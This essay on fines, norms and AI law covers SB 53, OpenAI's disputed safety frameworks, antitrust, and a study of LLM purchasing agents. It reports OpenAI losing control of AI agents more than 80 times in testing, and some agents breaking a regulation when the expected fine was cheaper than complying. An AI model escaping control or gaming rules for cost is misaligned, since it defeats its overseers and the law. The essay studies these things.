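A small fine can also weaken a norm. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The fine was less than 1% of the roughly 1,400 shekels that parents paid each month for day care.

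Late collections at these six centres rose over the following weeks to almost twice their earlier rate. They did not rise significantly at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

Suppose a parent would give up 25 shekels' worth of extra time at work to avoid feeling guilty towards the teacher. If the centre introduces a 10-shekel fine and she still feels as guilty, the guilt and the fine together deter her as much as a 35-shekel fine would alone. If she decides that the fine settles the matter, she stops feeling guilty and only the 10 shekels deter her. The centre would then have to charge more than 25 shekels to deter her as effectively as guilt did. If it later drops the fine and her guilt does not return, she has neither to deter her from being late.

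Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a simpler explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre might do if they were often late. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. A low statutory maximum could likewise show a company that the worst penalty it faces is small.

The day-care experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It covered only ten centres, so a few unpunctual families could have a large effect on the result, and later attempts to reproduce it have been mixed. Small charges also often reduce the behaviour they apply to, as economists would expect. In 2002 Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and shoppers cut their use by about 90%. Other shoppers could easily see the bags, and the government had explained the charge as a way to reduce litter, so carrying one became mildly embarrassing.

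The sums were trivial in Switzerland, Haifa and Ireland. People probably responded differently because the Swiss took their fine as a statement of duty, while the Haifa parents took theirs as a fee for a service. Legislators can influence this by how they describe a penalty, but can't be sure people will understand it as intended.

### Why nobody reported the duellists

A law can also fail because it forbids what most people around the offender accept. Louis XIII banned duelling in France in 1626, and he and his successor had officers executed for it. Yet French officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels or more during the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with over 4,000 deaths, according to a summary by economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson for VoxEU. The authorities needed participants or witnesses to report duels, and most of these people belonged to the circles that expected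 officers to fight.

Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses how far to go in some harmful practice, such as hiding sales from the tax authorities. The law sets a limit.
2. Each firm is then paired at random with a business partner and can see what the partner does. Both lose something if their practices don't match.
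3. A firm within the limit gains by reporting a partner who exceeds it, because the authorities force the partner's conduct down to the limit and fine it.
4. A firm that is itself over the limit stays silent. It already matches its partner, and a report might lead the authorities to audit it too.
5. Each firm therefore has less to fear from breaking the law when it expects more of the others to break it.

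Suppose a firm gains 40 by breaking the law and loses 100 if it is reported. Suppose also that firms report a law-breaking partner only if they obey the law themselves. If 80% of firms obey, a law-breaker expects to lose 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is more than it gains. If only 30% obey, it expects to lose 30, which is less than it gains. The two are equal when 40% obey. Two countries with the same statute can thus end up with very different levels of compliance, depending on how many firms people expected to obey at the start.

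In the model, a stricter law can also reduce obedience. A mild limit that 80% of firms already respect leaves only 20% breaking the law, and the rest will report them. Under a strict limit that only 30% respect, most firms that could report a violation are offenders themselves. Raising the loss from 100 to 150 would make the strict limit hold, since 0.3 × 150 = 45 is more than the gain of 40. But Acemoglu and Jackson find that although higher fines lead fewer firms to break the law, those that still do go further, because they can get away with it only when their partners are law-breakers too.

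Legislators can avoid this trap by tightening a law gradually. Once firms have adjusted to a mild limit, a slightly stricter one again puts only a minority in violation. The two economists cite smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later extended to offices. By then, many people expected clean air and were ready to complain.

The historical examples illustrate the theory but don't prove that whistle-blowing caused any of these outcomes. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a law making labs keep promises they wrote themselves would put few employees in the wrong, so employees could report a breach without condemning their own work. A law that banned frontier training would make almost everyone at a lab an offender, so officials could expect few reports from inside and would need another way to detect breaches, such as monitoring large data centres.

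Even a law close to the prevailing norm relies on employees to act against people they know. Jackson told Stanford's news service that the stigma of whistle-blowing is very hard to remove, because whistle-blowing often means reporting on one's own community (Parker, 2014, *Laws may be ineffective if they don't reflect social norms*). He suggested encouraging people to feel loyal to the wider public who may be harmed. Lab employees who already fear a catastrophe may need less encouragement than most.

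### California makes safety frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, as worded in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, "write, implement, comply with" it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists failure to follow one's own framework among the breaches that lead to a civil penalty, whereas breaking such a promise used to risk only a developer's reputation.

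The law also supports stigma by letting critics compare a company's promises with its conduct without waiting for the company to volunteer the evidence. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days.

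SB 53 reveals less about accidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which seems to have injured nobody, may therefore not qualify.

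The incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027. The summaries may help legislators see patterns, but the public won't know which company to blame, whereas OSHA's press releases worked because they named the employer.

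SB 53 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, and lets employees who sue successfully recover their lawyers' fees. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a skipped test may have to rely on older, more general laws.

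### What a million dollars means to a lab

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a developer with revenue of just over $500 million, that is slightly less than 0.2% of annual revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so the maximum is about 40 minutes of its revenue.

Suppose a lab with revenue of $13 billion a year, or $250 million a week, considers delaying a model for a week to finish its safeguards. If the model would raise that week's revenue by 1%, the delay would cost $2.5 million. The lab would save money by skipping the safeguards and paying the full penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. That could change if the state found several violations in one release, but it is not yet clear how courts will count them.

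California's legislators had considered much larger penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that an earlier bill, SB 1047, set penalties for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and for later violations at up to 30%. For a model that used $500 million of computing, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "a very light-touch approach".

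A penalty this small cannot deter a large lab by itself. But customers, investors and recruits might react more strongly to a court ruling that a lab broke the law than to a complaint from campaigners, because the ruling would be more credible. As with the Swiss voting fine, the sum may matter less than the official finding of wrongdoing. The lab could also learn, as the parents in Haifa did, that a breach costs little. No case has yet shown which effect is stronger.

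### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The watchdog argued that the rating required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

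OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

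The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them, because a company that drafts an unclear clause can later choose the reading that suits it. Under the law, a judge can decide which reading is correct, which stigma cannot do, but no court case over the model is publicly known.

A later allegation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in the framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project pointed out in September that OpenAI had since released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied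 with SB 53.

OpenAI did publish evaluations under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical". But the watchdog says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control, a danger the break-in at Hugging Face had just illustrated. OpenAI might argue that it had promised to assign the tiers but had never promised to publish them. That defence might not succeed, because SB 53 separately requires summaries of the assessments and their results.

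### The state's case against OpenAI

California has taken legal action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta sued on 16 November. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

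The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Those laws let the state seek more than SB 53's capped penalties. But broken promises are central to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

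The complaint also shows how legal powers can uncover facts that disapproval depends on. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No scorecard based on published documents could have included that number. Yet the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so even a prosecutor may struggle to learn what happens inside a lab.

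OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

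OpenAI had already begun taking such precautions, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such a law could protect established companies from smaller ones. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that young companies often could not afford to comply. Kimura acknowledged that the rules might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

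His objection is weaker for the current law, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, but it would be stronger if legislators lowered that threshold. OpenAI's motives matter less than the content of the rule, because a self-interested company can still ask for something useful. If a precaution is too expensive because a careless competitor skips it, a law requiring both companies to take it solves that problem directly.

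### Do binding promises become smaller promises?

Under SB 53, a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The attorney general can enforce a promise to pause at a defined danger threshold, but has almost nothing to enforce if a lab promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If the stricter promise carries the greater risk of a lawsuit, lawyers will advise against it.

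The law limits this only partly. A lab's framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use, but legislators did not specify how strict each rule has to be. A lab may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

There is little evidence that this happens. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and labs had been loosening their frameworks before the law applied. OpenAI's governance framework suggests the opposite. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks the company would assess, and both also appear in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside rules seem to have led OpenAI to promise more, though this doesn't show that it will keep those promises.

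The ban on misleading statements could discourage companies from speaking candidly as well as from making promises. A discussion of the law, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the argument that companies will find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 reduces this danger by exempting statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Lab leaders have also spoken about catastrophe since then.

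If legislators set a minimum standard, labs would have less incentive to promise little, because they could not go below it. But officials would have to decide how much testing is enough, and experts still disagree about that. Until experts agree, legislators could at least require each promise to name a test, a threshold and a deadline, so that a vague framework would itself break the law.

### When the law forbids competitors to agree

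Antitrust law, which protects competition, can obstruct a norm of restraint. In the United States, competitors may not agree to limit what they produce, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. An agreement between AI labs to delay stronger models could fall under that ban even if every lab feared a catastrophe.

Chatbot subscribers sued the labs on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that they allege the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal deal. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. American courts have also long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, as the employees did in their July petition.

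The suit could still make labs more guarded. A norm of restraint depends on each company believing that the others will comply, and companies can build that belief most easily by talking to each other. Lawyers should worry most about a conditional promise, such as an offer to pause if a named rival does, because it resembles an invitation to agree. A promise to pause regardless of others is legally safer, but it puts a company at a much greater disadvantage if its rivals continue.

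Good intentions are a poor defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court replied that this argument should be made to Congress.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work need not wait for one. Supporters of a waiver can point out that the public gains little when companies compete by skipping tests. Opponents fear that companies would use safety meetings to coordinate prices or keep out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

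Opponents of letting AI labs agree on safety standards have a good example in European carmakers. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, and in 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Labs could likewise use their permission to agree on low standards.

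Guidance seems enough for sharing test methods and warnings, because sharing them does not limit anyone's output. A joint pause would, and although the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, customers could still sue. A pause lasting months would be safest if legislators ordered or explicitly authorised it and officials attended the companies' discussions to check that they covered nothing else.

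### How AI agents respond to rules and disapproval

Companies increasingly let AI agents make decisions that the law regulates, such as which supplier to use. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a purchasing assistant called Penny. A colleague asked Penny to choose a printer toner supplier. The cheapest toner cost $2,800, while the cheapest from a supplier with an environmental certificate cost $5,200 and took longer to arrive. The researchers varied what Penny knew about a state regulation on such certificates and ran each version 25 times per model.

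| What the model read, with no penalty mentioned | Average share choosing a certified supplier |
|---|---|
| The state has enacted a regulation, and the legal department "wanted us to be aware" | 69% |
| Competitors have begun to require certificates | 80% |
| The local business press has named companies without certified suppliers | 92% |
| Community groups have criticised such companies | 94% |

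So disapproval seemed to influence the models more than an unenforced law did, but the wording of the law explains much of the gap. When the note said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, again without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. The messages about disapproval also contained hints about what the employer wanted. One said that the leadership had raised the criticism at a staff meeting, and another that the publicity department had asked staff to be thoughtful. Okamoto and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether these messages replaced the note about the regulation or came before it.

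Some models treated a fine as a price. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied with the firmly worded rule every time, but only 34% of the time when the note added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, as the researchers assumed, the expected fine was $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by choosing the cheapest supplier. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini again complied every time. Five other models complied every time even with the small fine, so this behavior depends on the model, and a company could test for it before choosing one.

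News of someone else's punishment had a large effect, much as OSHA's press releases did. When the regulation was softly worded and the fine small, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. After it read that another office of the same company had been fined, the rate rose to 92%.

The models may just have inferred from each message what the employer would want, so these results don't show that they feel shame or respect the law. The experiment covered one kind of purchase, and most of the models were open-weight systems weaker than the best available in 2026. Compliance was also fragile. With the softly worded rule and the small fine, a remark that the toner had to arrive quickly cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.
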